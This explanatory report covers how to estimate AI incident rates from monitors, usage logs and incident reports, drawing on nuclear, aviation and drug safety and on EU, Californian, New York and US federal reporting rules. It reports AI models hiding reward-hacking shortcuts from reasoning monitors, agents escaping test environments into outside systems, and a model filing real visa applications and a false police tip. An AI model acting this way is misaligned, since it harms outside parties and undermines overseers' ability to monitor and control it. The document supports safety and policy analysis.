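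Developers have not always monitored all of their systems' activity, so the usage record should give the number of monitored sessions as well as the total. Suppose a monitor covers 600,000 of a million sessions, catches 90 per cent of the attempts in them, and flags 54. The attempt rate is 54 / (0.9 × 600,000), or 100 per million sessions. Using the full million in place of 600,000 would give only 60 per million. The rate of 100 per million applies to all the sessions only if attempts are as common in the unmonitored sessions as in the monitored ones.

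### Counting use without revealing conversations

Exposure is the easiest number to fill in automatically, because a developer can publish totals without publishing anyone's conversations. Totals that cover only a few users can still reveal private information. For example, if only one hospital in a region uses a certain agent, a regional count shows how much that hospital uses it.

One solution is differential privacy, in which software adds random noise to each total to hide any one user's contribution. With a standard type of noise, the typical size of the error is

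standard deviation = √2 × c / ε

c is the maximum number of sessions one user can add to the total, and a smaller ε gives more privacy. If c is 100 and ε is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 1,400 sessions. This is 0.14 per cent of a million sessions, far less than the uncertainty in a count of two harmful events. But it would make a total of 1,000 sessions useless, so the developer could not break its usage down into many small groups by version, permission and task.

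The limit of 100 would also leave out most of a business's activity if it runs an agent thousands of times a day. Raising the limit would count more of that activity but require more noise. Harmful events are too rare for this method. Even if each user could add at most one event, the noise would have a standard deviation of 14, which would hide a count of 2. Harmful events therefore need individual records with restricted access, while the developer can publish the usage totals.

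### Why most alerts may be false

Software that detects rare events can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a million sessions contain 10 harmful events. A monitor catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other sessions:

10 × 0.99 ≈ 10 true alerts
999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

Only about 1 alert in 100 is a real event, so a company that reported every alert would overstate the event rate about a hundredfold.

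Subtracting the expected 1,000 false alarms would not solve the problem. The actual number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 32, roughly three times the number of real events. An error in the assumed false-alarm rate could distort the estimate even more. If the true rate were 0.11 per cent instead of the assumed 0.1, the monitor would raise about 100 more false alarms, and the analyst would estimate about 110 events instead of 10.

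People therefore have to check the alerts, which would take about 170 hours at ten minutes each. A second program could reduce this work. If it kept all the real incidents and wrongly confirmed 1 per cent of the false alarms, about 10 real incidents and 10 false alarms would remain. But two programs built on the same foundation model may make the same mistakes, and the second would then remove fewer false alarms. An incident report should state whether a person confirmed the event.

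False alarms matter less when the software counts something more common. A developer might use a similar program to measure exposure by counting conversations about self-harm. If 1,500 in a million conversations were about self-harm, the program would flag about 2,500, including 1,000 false alarms. The same error in the false-alarm rate would change the estimate by only about 7 per cent.

### How pressure can degrade the data

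Some monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts. This can reveal shortcuts, such as code that passes a test without solving the problem. But the reasoning becomes less informative if training penalises the model for what it writes there.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. A forum post, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent during the run. In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning,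 mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall in open discussion.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, the figures for every 100 shortcuts at the start would be:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Shortcut use rose, but an analyst who counted only the shortcuts that the model mentioned would report a fall of 10 per cent, and one who counted words related to shortcuts would report a fall of 61 per cent.

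Google's figures come from a small run that was not part of any production model, so the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere. A developer that uses a model's written reasoning to count events should still record whether training penalised that reasoning, and check the trend in the counts against evidence that does not depend on the reasoning, such as the code the model submitted.

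## Did standardised reporting improve risk estimates in other industries?

Nuclear operators, airlines and drug companies have filed standardised safety reports for decades. These reports improved probability estimates when somebody also recorded exposure, such as the number of pump starts, flights or days on a drug. Without exposure data, the reports helped analysts discover hazards but not measure how often those hazards caused harm.

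### Nuclear failure rates

The Reactor Safety Study had to take many of its failure rates from other industries. American analysts can now use data from the reactors themselves. Idaho National Laboratory's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates* covers how often parts such as pumps fail to start or to keep running, how often tests and maintenance put them out of service, and how often initiating events occur. It measures exposure in attempted starts, hours of running or years of reactor operation.

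Eide, Wierman and colleagues published the first set of these averages in *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (2007), using data mostly from 1998 to 2002. Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt (2021) extended the data to 2020. The updates matter because performance has generally improved since the 1980s and early 1990s, so a risk model that used failure rates from that period would tend to overestimate failures. The individual failure reports belong to an industry body and are confidential, but the averages are public.

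An analyst studying one plant uses the industry average as a prior and updates it with the plant's own record. Suppose the industry data on diesel generators are given the same weight as a record of 1 failure in 200 starts, and the plant's generators have failed 3 times in 100 starts. Adding the two records gives 4 failures in 300 starts, or 1.3 per cent, which is between the industry's 0.5 per cent and the plant's 3 per cent.

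The analyst should first check that the plant belongs in the group. Under this prior, the probability of three or more failures in 100 starts is only about 4 per cent, so the plant's generators may differ from the rest. *Appendix B Generic Failure Data*, which adapts the tables by Ma and colleagues, repeats their advice to check that the prior is consistent with the plant's data.

### How close an event came to core damage

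American nuclear operators must file a licensee event report when certain failures, shutdowns or unsafe conditions occur. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses these reports to look for precursors, events that could have led to core damage if more equipment had failed. It set up its precursor programme in 1979 in response to the Lewis group's review of the Reactor Safety Study, according to an NRC policy paper.

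The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes two calculations, both of which use risk models of individual plants. If an initiating event has occurred, such as a loss of outside power, analysts calculate the probability of core damage given that event and any other failures that came with it. If equipment was faulty but no initiating event occurred, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted:

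added probability = (core-damage frequency with the fault − normal frequency) × duration

Suppose a broken generator raises the frequency of core damage from 1 in 100,000 per year to 3 in 100,000 per year, and the fault lasts three months. The added probability of core damage is 2/100,000 per year × 0.25 years, or 5 in a million. The NRC counts a fault as a precursor if it raises this probability by at least 1 in a million.

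In July 2024, a reactor at the South Texas Project lost outside power and shut down automatically, and its emergency generators and auxiliary water pumps started. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, gives the probability of core damage as 4 × 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 250,000. This figure could not have come from an ordinary incident count, because the event damaged no fuel.

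Operators had a legal duty to report, and they filed 165 reports that year. NRC staff screened out 141 and analysed the other 24, of which 8 described precursors. One of the 8 covered two reactors, so the reports yielded 9 precursors. The NRC needed an inspection to find a tenth, which no operator had covered in these reports.

The number of precursors is a poor measure of total risk. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in March 2024 had a core-damage probability of 6 × 10⁻⁶, higher than that of the South Texas event, but the NRC did not count it as a precursor because it fell below Waterford's threshold of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. Each plant has its own threshold for initiating events, based on a standard loss of cooling equipment. Precursors also differ greatly in severity. Of the 74 from 2015 to 2024, 2 accounted for about 65 per cent of the total risk.

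The total of 74 is the lowest for any ten-year period since the programme began. Hunter also found no statistically significant increase in any group of precursors, and concluded that the industry's risk management and the NRC's oversight are effective. But a real increase can fail to reach significance when counts are small, which weakens this evidence. For example, the last three years had 16 precursors involving emergency diesel generators, equalling the record from 1990 to 1992, yet the ten-year trend for that group was not significant.

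Nuclear reporting has therefore improved some risk estimates more than others. Failure rates for common parts and frequencies of common initiating events come directly from pooled records. But the probability of core damage still comes from a model, and the precursor calculation will omit any accident sequence that the model omits.

### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington after the crew misunderstood an air traffic clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake there and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning everyone else. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes how the crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in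 April 1976.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics voluntarily send reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation and pays for most of the system, but NASA runs it because NASA cannot punish anyone. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details, then destroy the original reports. The system has received more than 2.3 million reports.

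The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) promises not to use the reports in enforcement, except for those about crimes or accidents. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if they meet four conditions:

- the violation was accidental
- it involved no crime, accident or lack of competence
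- the FAA had not found the person in violation in the previous five years
- the person reported it to NASA within 10 days

These protections encourage people to admit mistakes, but they do not make the reports a representative sample. NASA's *Runway Incursions* (2008), a set of 50 reports, warns that the number of reports on a problem cannot show how common the problem is. NASA received several thousand reports a year of aircraft straying from their assigned altitude, but did not know whether these covered more than half of all such events or only a small fraction. One area may also appear to have more near-collisions than another because its pilots are more willing to report them.

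NASA treats the number of reports as a lower limit on the number of events. This is safe only after analysts remove duplicates and errors. In NASA's set of runway reports, two pilots separately reported the same regional jet taking off from a North Carolina airport as one of the pilots was about to land. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains that analysts combine reports of the same event into one record. They may phone the person who reported it, but they do not investigate further.

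The briefing also shows how hard it is to interpret a trend without exposure data. Reports fell by 39 per cent, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. The fall could reflect fewer flights, safer flights or less willingness to report. The FAA advises against using ASRS data for trends in general, but considers the data very effective for finding hazards and accident precursors. NASA has used the reports to send more than 8,150 safety alerts, which can lead to repairs or clearer procedures without anyone estimating a rate.

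NASA also tried to measure rates by surveying pilots. *Aviation Safety* (GAO, 2009), a review by the US Congress's audit office, judged the project's design appropriate but found problems with sampling. Later that year, *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) reported that an outside assessment had concluded that nobody should use the results to measure rates or trends. Surveying a sample of people about their experience can in principle avoid the bias of voluntary reports, but only if the sample and the answers are reliable.

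### Recording ordinary flights

Flight-data monitoring uses data from routine flights instead of reports of trouble. Airlines download data from the aircraft's recorders and use software to find events such as a steep descent close to the ground. The Nigeria Civil Aviation Authority's *Flight Data Analysis Programme* recommends keeping data from all flights if possible. The exposure then includes uneventful flights, which no pilot would report.

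The Flight Safety Foundation's *2008 Annual C-FOQA Statistical Summary Report* pooled data from 6,621 flights by 24 business jets, totalling 13,814 hours, so it could calculate event rates with margins of error. If the data contained no events of a given type, the rule of three would put the rate below about 1 in 2,200 flights, assuming that the flights were independent and the software would have detected any such event.

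The recorders also measure things that people misjudge, such as how far an aircraft drops in turbulence. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates often differ considerably from the recorded distance. But flight data may not explain why a crew descended too fast, so analysts also need the pilots' accounts. The FAA has worked on combining the two kinds of data from many airlines.

The American monitoring programme is voluntary, and the FAA receives combined data without names. Agreeing on the legal protections took about ten years of discussion and rule-making with airlines and pilot unions, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. Like other near-miss data, the programme's data give the rate of unstable landings but not the chance that one ends in a crash.

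### Side effects of medicines

Drug regulators use a similar combination of reports and routine records. In the United States, doctors and patients can report a suspected side effect to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and drug companies must pass on the reports they receive. These are called spontaneous reports because they come from people who happened to notice a problem and suspected the drug. As with counts of AI incidents, regulators cannot estimate a rate from these reports unless they also know the exposure (how many people took the drug, and for how long) and the probability that a side effect is reported. The reports also include some patients who would have fallen ill without the drug.

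To find drugs that deserve a closer look, analysts use disproportionality analysis. They compare the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular illness with the share for all other drugs. The numbers here are invented:

| | Reports of liver injury | All other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Liver injury accounts for 3 per cent of reports on Drug X and 1 per cent on other drugs, so the proportional reporting ratio is

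(30 / 1,000) / (1,000 / 100,000) = 3

One common rule treats a ratio of 2 or more as a signal if there are at least three cases and chance is an unlikely explanation. The ratio of 3 does not mean that Drug X triples the risk of liver injury. Suppose 1 in 10 cases gets reported, so the 30 reports represent 300 injuries. The table would be the same whether a million people took the drug and 3 in 10,000 were injured, or 10,000 people took it and 3 in 100 were injured.

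The ratio can also change even if the number of liver injuries stays the same. If a news story prompted another 1,000 reports of nausea from Drug X, liver injury would make up only 1.5 per cent of the drug's reports. The ratio would fall to 1.5 and the signal would disappear.

Analysts could apply the same calculation to AI incidents, for example to check whether reports about one chatbot mention self-harm unusually often. A high ratio would be a good reason to examine that chatbot's logs.

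The FDA measures rates with its Sentinel system, which draws on the records of health insurers and other healthcare organisations. Prescriptions show who received a drug and for how long, and later diagnoses show who became ill. Each organisation keeps its own records in a common format, runs the FDA's analysis program on them, and returns mainly summary results. AI developers could answer questions about their logs in the same way, without handing over users' conversations.

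Accounting for exposure can greatly change a risk estimate, as it did for the blood thinner dabigatran. After the drug's American launch in 2010, the FDA received many more reports of serious bleeding for dabigatran than for warfarin, an older blood thinner. Doctors already knew that warfarin caused bleeding, so they may have been less likely to report it. In a 2012 safety communication, the FDA compared new users of the two drugs using Sentinel's pilot system. The combined rate of bleeding in the gut and brain was 1.8 to 2.6 times as high with warfarin as with dabigatran.

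Even when the number of users is known, comparing incident rates can mislead, because patients who receive a new drug may differ in age or health from those who receive an old one. In 2014, the FDA published a study of more than 134,000 older patients that adjusted for such differences. It found that dabigatran users had less bleeding in the brain but more major bleeding in the gut than warfarin users. Users of new and old AI systems may also differ. A company that gives a new agent only to its most skilled staff could see fewer failures even if the agent were no safer.

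### Which conditions do foundation models meet?

Five conditions helped these industries estimate rates, although none of the three depended equally on all of them:

| Condition | Nuclear power | Flight-data monitoring | Medicines | Foundation models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar units | Comparable parts in many reactors | Aircraft of the same type | Patients on the same drug | Partly: same model, but different tools, permissions and tasks |
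| Known exposure | Starts, hours and reactor-years | Flights and hours | Prescriptions and time on the drug | Developers have logs; outsiders usually lack them |
| Stable design | Often for decades | Often for decades | Same active ingredient | Rarely: developers may replace a model within months |
| Duty to report | Yes, for listed events | No; airlines take part voluntarily | Yes for companies, no for patients | Partly, for some serious incidents |
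| Body that analyses the data | NRC and Idaho National Laboratory | Airlines and the FAA | FDA | No body that routinely pools developers' logs |

A duty to report matters most when the data depend on someone deciding to file a report. Dixon and Frase cite a comparison from New York, where the state's mandatory system for recording medical harm recorded 11,028 events from 1998 to 2003, while a national voluntary system received 176 from the state over a similar period. Part of this 63-fold gap may exist because the voluntary system covered only the most serious events. Within participating airlines, flight-data monitoring does not depend on someone filing a report, because it records flights whether or not anyone notices a mistake.

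Exposure is the condition AI developers could meet most quickly, by publishing usage records broken down by model version and permissions. The breakdown would also make units more comparable. Analysts should still check that a new deployment's failures are consistent with the pooled rate, as nuclear analysts do for a new plant.

The lack of stable designs is harder to fix, but it matters less for common failures because foundation models accumulate use so quickly. The American nuclear fleet, with about 95 reactors, accumulates roughly 950 reactor-years in ten years. A popular agent could run a million sessions in a day. If it fails once in 100,000 sessions, the developer could expect 10 failures that day, enough for a rough estimate long before the next version. A failure that occurs once in a billion sessions would take almost three years to appear on average, and by then the developer would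 probably have replaced the agent.

Some safeguards may stay in use across successive models, much as one type of pump can be used in several reactor designs. A developer could then combine records of the same monitor across several models. However, the monitor's miss rate also depends on how well each model conceals its actions, so a low miss rate with one model may not hold for the next.

Records from these industries are less useful for estimating the risk of deliberate misuse, because they mainly cover equipment faults, human error and biological reactions rather than attackers who change tactics.

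## What must developers report by law, and who sees it?

As of December 2026, the EU and California require developers of the most advanced AI models to report serious incidents, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The reporting thresholds are so high or unclear that the public has learned of recent failures by AI agents in other ways. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a brief from the AI policy research group GovAI, lists the sources as independent research, government evaluators, and disclosures by AI companies and victims. The reports may also be of little use to outside risk modellers, because officials can keep them confidential and California and New York do not require them to include exposure.

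| | EU: Article 55 and Code of Practice | EU: Article 73 | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | US federal practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026; Code voluntary | Main high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 or later | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Voluntary, from October 2026 |
| Who reports | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Organisations training or evaluating highly capable agents |
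| Threshold | Serious incident | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Essentially California's | Significant uninstructed actions that compromise controls |
| Deadline | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 2 to 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | None binding |
| Near misses | Only alongside a serious incident, under the Code | No | No, apart from some deception by models | Essentially as in California | Yes |
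| Training and internal use | Disputed | Mainly systems on the market | Yes, if the event meets the threshold | Yes, if the event meets the threshold | Yes |
| Evaluation results | In a separate model report | Not in the incident report | Summaries in separate reports | Summaries in separate reports | Not required |
| Who may read reports | AI Office and national authorities | National authorities | State officials, who may share them | New state office | NIST, NSA and CISA |

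### The EU's two reporting duties

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The reports go to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

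The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper (2025) points out that many of these terms are vague or undefined.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines for a signatory's first report: 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The report should cover the chain of events, the root cause, and any near-miss data connected with the incident. Those data would help to find causes, but they would bias estimates of rates because the AI Office would receive near misses only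 from systems that later failed badly.

Signatories send evaluation results to the AI Office separately, in a report on each model before its release. They publish a summary where this is needed to manage the risk.

Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and applies equally to those built on foundation models. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains that providers report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the deadline starts when the provider establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider may send an incomplete report first and the rest later. These reports could eventually show how often products do harm. However, few are likely before December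 2027, because EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the main duties for high-risk systems.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which train foundation models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
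- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single event
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- deception by a model to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

Only the last kind requires no actual harm, and it excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it.

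Developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The public cannot obtain the reports through records requests, and CalMatters (2025) reports that even the copies for legislators and the governor may have trade secrets blacked out. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, also lets officials share reports with the federal government and other state agencies, but they must first strongly consider trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security.

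Outsiders will get an annual summary with anonymised totals. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude that none of the year's breakouts, in which agents left their test environments, clearly met the definition of a critical safety incident. The summary could therefore show a total of zero even if there were many breakouts.

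Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. SB 53 does not require a common format for the underlying test results, so the results may be hard to compare between companies.

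New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the act now defines large developers by revenue instead of computing power. National Law Review gives the new threshold as $500 million, the same as California's. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is shorter, at 72 hours compared with California's 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois's SB 315 also sets a 72-hour limit, and both it and the RAISE Act use essentially the same definition of an incident as California's SB 53, according to Fischer and Presta.

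A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. According to IRMI, each report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. California requires the same four items. An analyst could learn from these that an initiating event occurred, but not how many sessions had run without one or which safeguards failed, unless the developer included this in the description.

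In New York, members of the public can also report incidents. This could reveal events that a developer missed or concealed, but it makes duplicate reports more likely.

### The federal process

No US federal law clearly requires AI developers to report breakouts. In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed unintended actions by its models, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The task force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the disclosure process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

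The day after that decision, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI. The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent, without being told to, does something significant that breaches the limits or oversight its operator has set. The action can occur during development, evaluation or use, and it counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. A near miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

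These definitions differ from those in the agent example, where an incident requires actual harm. If an agent tries to delete a live database and does no damage, the event is a near miss in a harm model, but it could be a control incident under the federal practices. Anyone who combines the two kinds of record must first re-sort the events by outcome. The federal definition also excludes actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions, so control incidents would help estimate how often agents overstep on their own but not how often attackers hijack them.

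Besides notification, the practices include preserving evidence, keeping tamper-resistant logs and analysing root causes. Companies should also set their own criteria for rating severity, because a common scale is still listed as future work. Two companies could therefore give the same event different ratings. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists information sharing and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users among the areas that need more work.

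### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. GovAI reports that California officials considered the breach below the state's reporting threshold. The first three kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or enormous damage. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer and materially increase catastrophic risk, so an escape from a test environment does not qualify by itself. The RAISE Act would probably have led to the same result had it been in force.

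OpenAI notified the EU of the breach, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this breach was reportable, although future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta say it arguably falls outside the definition of a serious incident because it caused none of the listed harms. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but are not binding.

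A second dispute is whether the AI Act covers tests run before a model's release. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, reports that lawyers think this exemption covers the tests. But Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that stem from a model's development, which would make little sense if the Act did not apply to anything before release. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the Commission's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic as the first test of this question. The AI Office sent both companies formal requests for information after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient.

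OpenAI has not formally reported every breach. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company had filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, which was discovered later, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with OpenAI. An analyst who counted only formal reports would miss this incident.

The Hugging Face disclosure was unusually detailed. OpenAI published a technical report and allowed METR to investigate. A risk modeller can use these to trace the path from a test environment to an outside victim and identify which safeguards failed along the way. GovAI cautions that the limited scope of such voluntary investigations left important questions unanswered.

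To estimate the frequency of escapes, the modeller would also need the number of comparable evaluation runs. If there were one escape in 10,000 independent runs, the 95 per cent range for the escape rate would be about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. With one escape in a million runs, both ends would be a hundred times lower. The modeller would also need the number of attempts that the test environment contained, to tell whether escapes are rare because the agent rarely tries or because the barrier usually holds.

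The discovery also made companies look harder. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, note that developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Some of the rise in known breakouts during the autumn of 2026 therefore occurred because incidents were more likely to be reported. An analyst should date each event by when it happened, and should not treat the records for earlier months as complete unless companies searched their old logs as thoroughly as their new ones.

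### Anthropic's 20 visa applications

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department in May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted it. The department processed none of the applications and said that its systems were never compromised.

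California's law would not have required Anthropic to report this event, since nobody was hurt and nothing in the account suggests that the model deceived Anthropic. In the EU, the event would probably not count as a serious incident even if the Act covered testing. But as Hoefer observes, it resembles a control incident under the federal practices, because the model left a practice environment and entered a live government process. Anthropic itself reported the event to the government.

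This disclosure is more useful for estimation than most news stories because it gives both a count and a trigger. The trigger identifies a conditional probability to include in an event tree, namely the chance that the model uses a live system when the practice one fails. But estimating that chance also requires the number of sessions in which the practice form failed to load, which the disclosure omits. To illustrate with invented figures, the model filed a real application in half of those sessions if there were 40, but in only 0.5 per cent if there were 4,000. Anthropic could get the real number from its test logs, if it kept them.

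The 20 applications may not be independent events either. If they came from repeated runs of the same task, they are good evidence about that task but much weaker evidence about other kinds of form.

### Why companies under-report

A candid report may contain what failed, when the company found out, and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that this information would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. The criminal risk may be small. According to Fischer and Presta, the main US hacking law requires proof of intentional access, and when an AI system acts on its own, it is unclear who is responsible. Companies may still want to stay silent to avoid lawsuits, lost customers and closer attention from regulators.

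A simple calculation, again with invented numbers, shows the incentive. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company $2 million in legal claims and lost business. If it says nothing, there is a 10 per cent chance that the incident comes out anyway, which would cost $9 million plus a $1 million fine, the maximum for a violation of SB 53. The expected cost of silence is

0.1 × ($9 million + $1 million) = $1 million

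The company saves money by staying quiet. Doubling the fine would raise the expected cost of silence by only $100,000, but raising the chance of discovery to 30 per cent would bring that cost to $3 million and make reporting cheaper. Audits and whistleblowers can therefore matter more than fines, because they make discovery more likely. SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York's final law omits whistleblower protections and third-party audits.

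Concerns about trade secrets and security also discourage developers from reporting details. A description of how an agent got out of its test environment might reveal how the developer trains its models, or help an attacker repeat the escape elsewhere.

OpenAI took a month to tell Australia's government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then sent the notice to a general public inbox. The company later apologised and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation. A deadline that allows an incomplete first report, as in Article 73, addresses this problem.

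A reporting deadline that starts at discovery does not limit how long an incident can go unnoticed. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October. A 72-hour limit from discovery would still have left more than two months between the incident and the report. To estimate how many recent incidents are still undetected, an analyst needs the dates of both the incident and its discovery, but California and New York require reports to include only the first of these dates.

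### Proposals for better reports

GovAI makes seven recommendations. The first two would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Together they would probably make both the Hugging Face breach and the visa applications reportable. The third would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events. The fourth and fifth would make it easier to trace an action to a particular agent and specify which data developers must preserve. The sixth is to pilot safe harbours. The last is to require plans for fixing failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

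These changes would help analysts most in structuring a risk model and estimating the probability that safeguards fail. None of the seven would require developers to report total usage, so analysts would still lack a denominator for incident rates unless regulators added that requirement.

A safe harbour limits the legal consequences for a company that reports promptly and in good faith. In the example above, the safe harbour would have to cut the cost of reporting from $2 million to below $1 million to change the company's decision. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) recommends protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in the reporting framework. It also suggests that developers pay a deposit before joining and get it back in stages if they participate in good faith.

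The protection has to be narrow. If it covered the harm itself, a company could escape a victim's claim by reporting the incident. Aviation's voluntary system avoids this by excluding crimes and accidents and by leaving regulators free to act on other evidence. The EU already has a weaker safeguard. According to act legal, the Commission states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may reassure a company's lawyers, but it does not stop a plaintiff from using the facts in the report. Analysts should expect the number of reports to rise when any safe harbour begins, even if the systems are no more dangerous.

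Tiered access could reduce the conflict between detail and secrecy. The public could see event counts, usage totals and model versions, approved researchers could work with individual records, and only investigators would see exploit details and raw logs. California's annual totals are a start, but they include no exposure data. In a workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues also favour tiered disclosure and call for institutions that can maintain and update risk models, but they don't specify who should run these institutions.

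A neutral body could receive reports without deciding on penalties. Wei and Heim distinguish systems run by regulators from those run by other government agencies, and discuss requiring reports above a threshold while accepting voluntary ones below it. In the United States, NIST could run a system of the second kind because it does not regulate AI developers. Companies might still hesitate to report if their reports also went to security agencies or to the official who designs the White House process.

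Developers already have a private channel for sharing information about risks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but how they use it is unclear. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body behind the agreement, stresses timely notification of people who can act on the information in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. Such notification may help companies fix a flaw quickly, but it gives outside analysts no data.

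### The case against wide mandates

Wider reporting duties would cost more, particularly where they overlap. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes how a single cyber incident at an American utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. An AI developer could soon have to report one event to the AI Office, to three states and through a federal process. Overlapping reports also create duplicates unless all the recipients use the same event number.

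Requiring developers to report near misses could also overwhelm officials with trivial reports. Suppose a popular agent runs a million sessions a day and attempts an unauthorised action in 1 session in 10,000. If each attempt needed a separate report and an hour of review, this one agent would generate 36,500 reports a year and occupy about 20 full-time staff. This is a strong argument against requiring a separate report for every near miss, but developers could still count near misses automatically and file individual reports only for events that got past a safeguard.

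If the law requires developers to report every near miss they find, some may search less thoroughly and so know less than they would without the mandate. Regulators could counter this by requiring developers to disclose how much activity they monitor and by having auditors check a random sample of logs.

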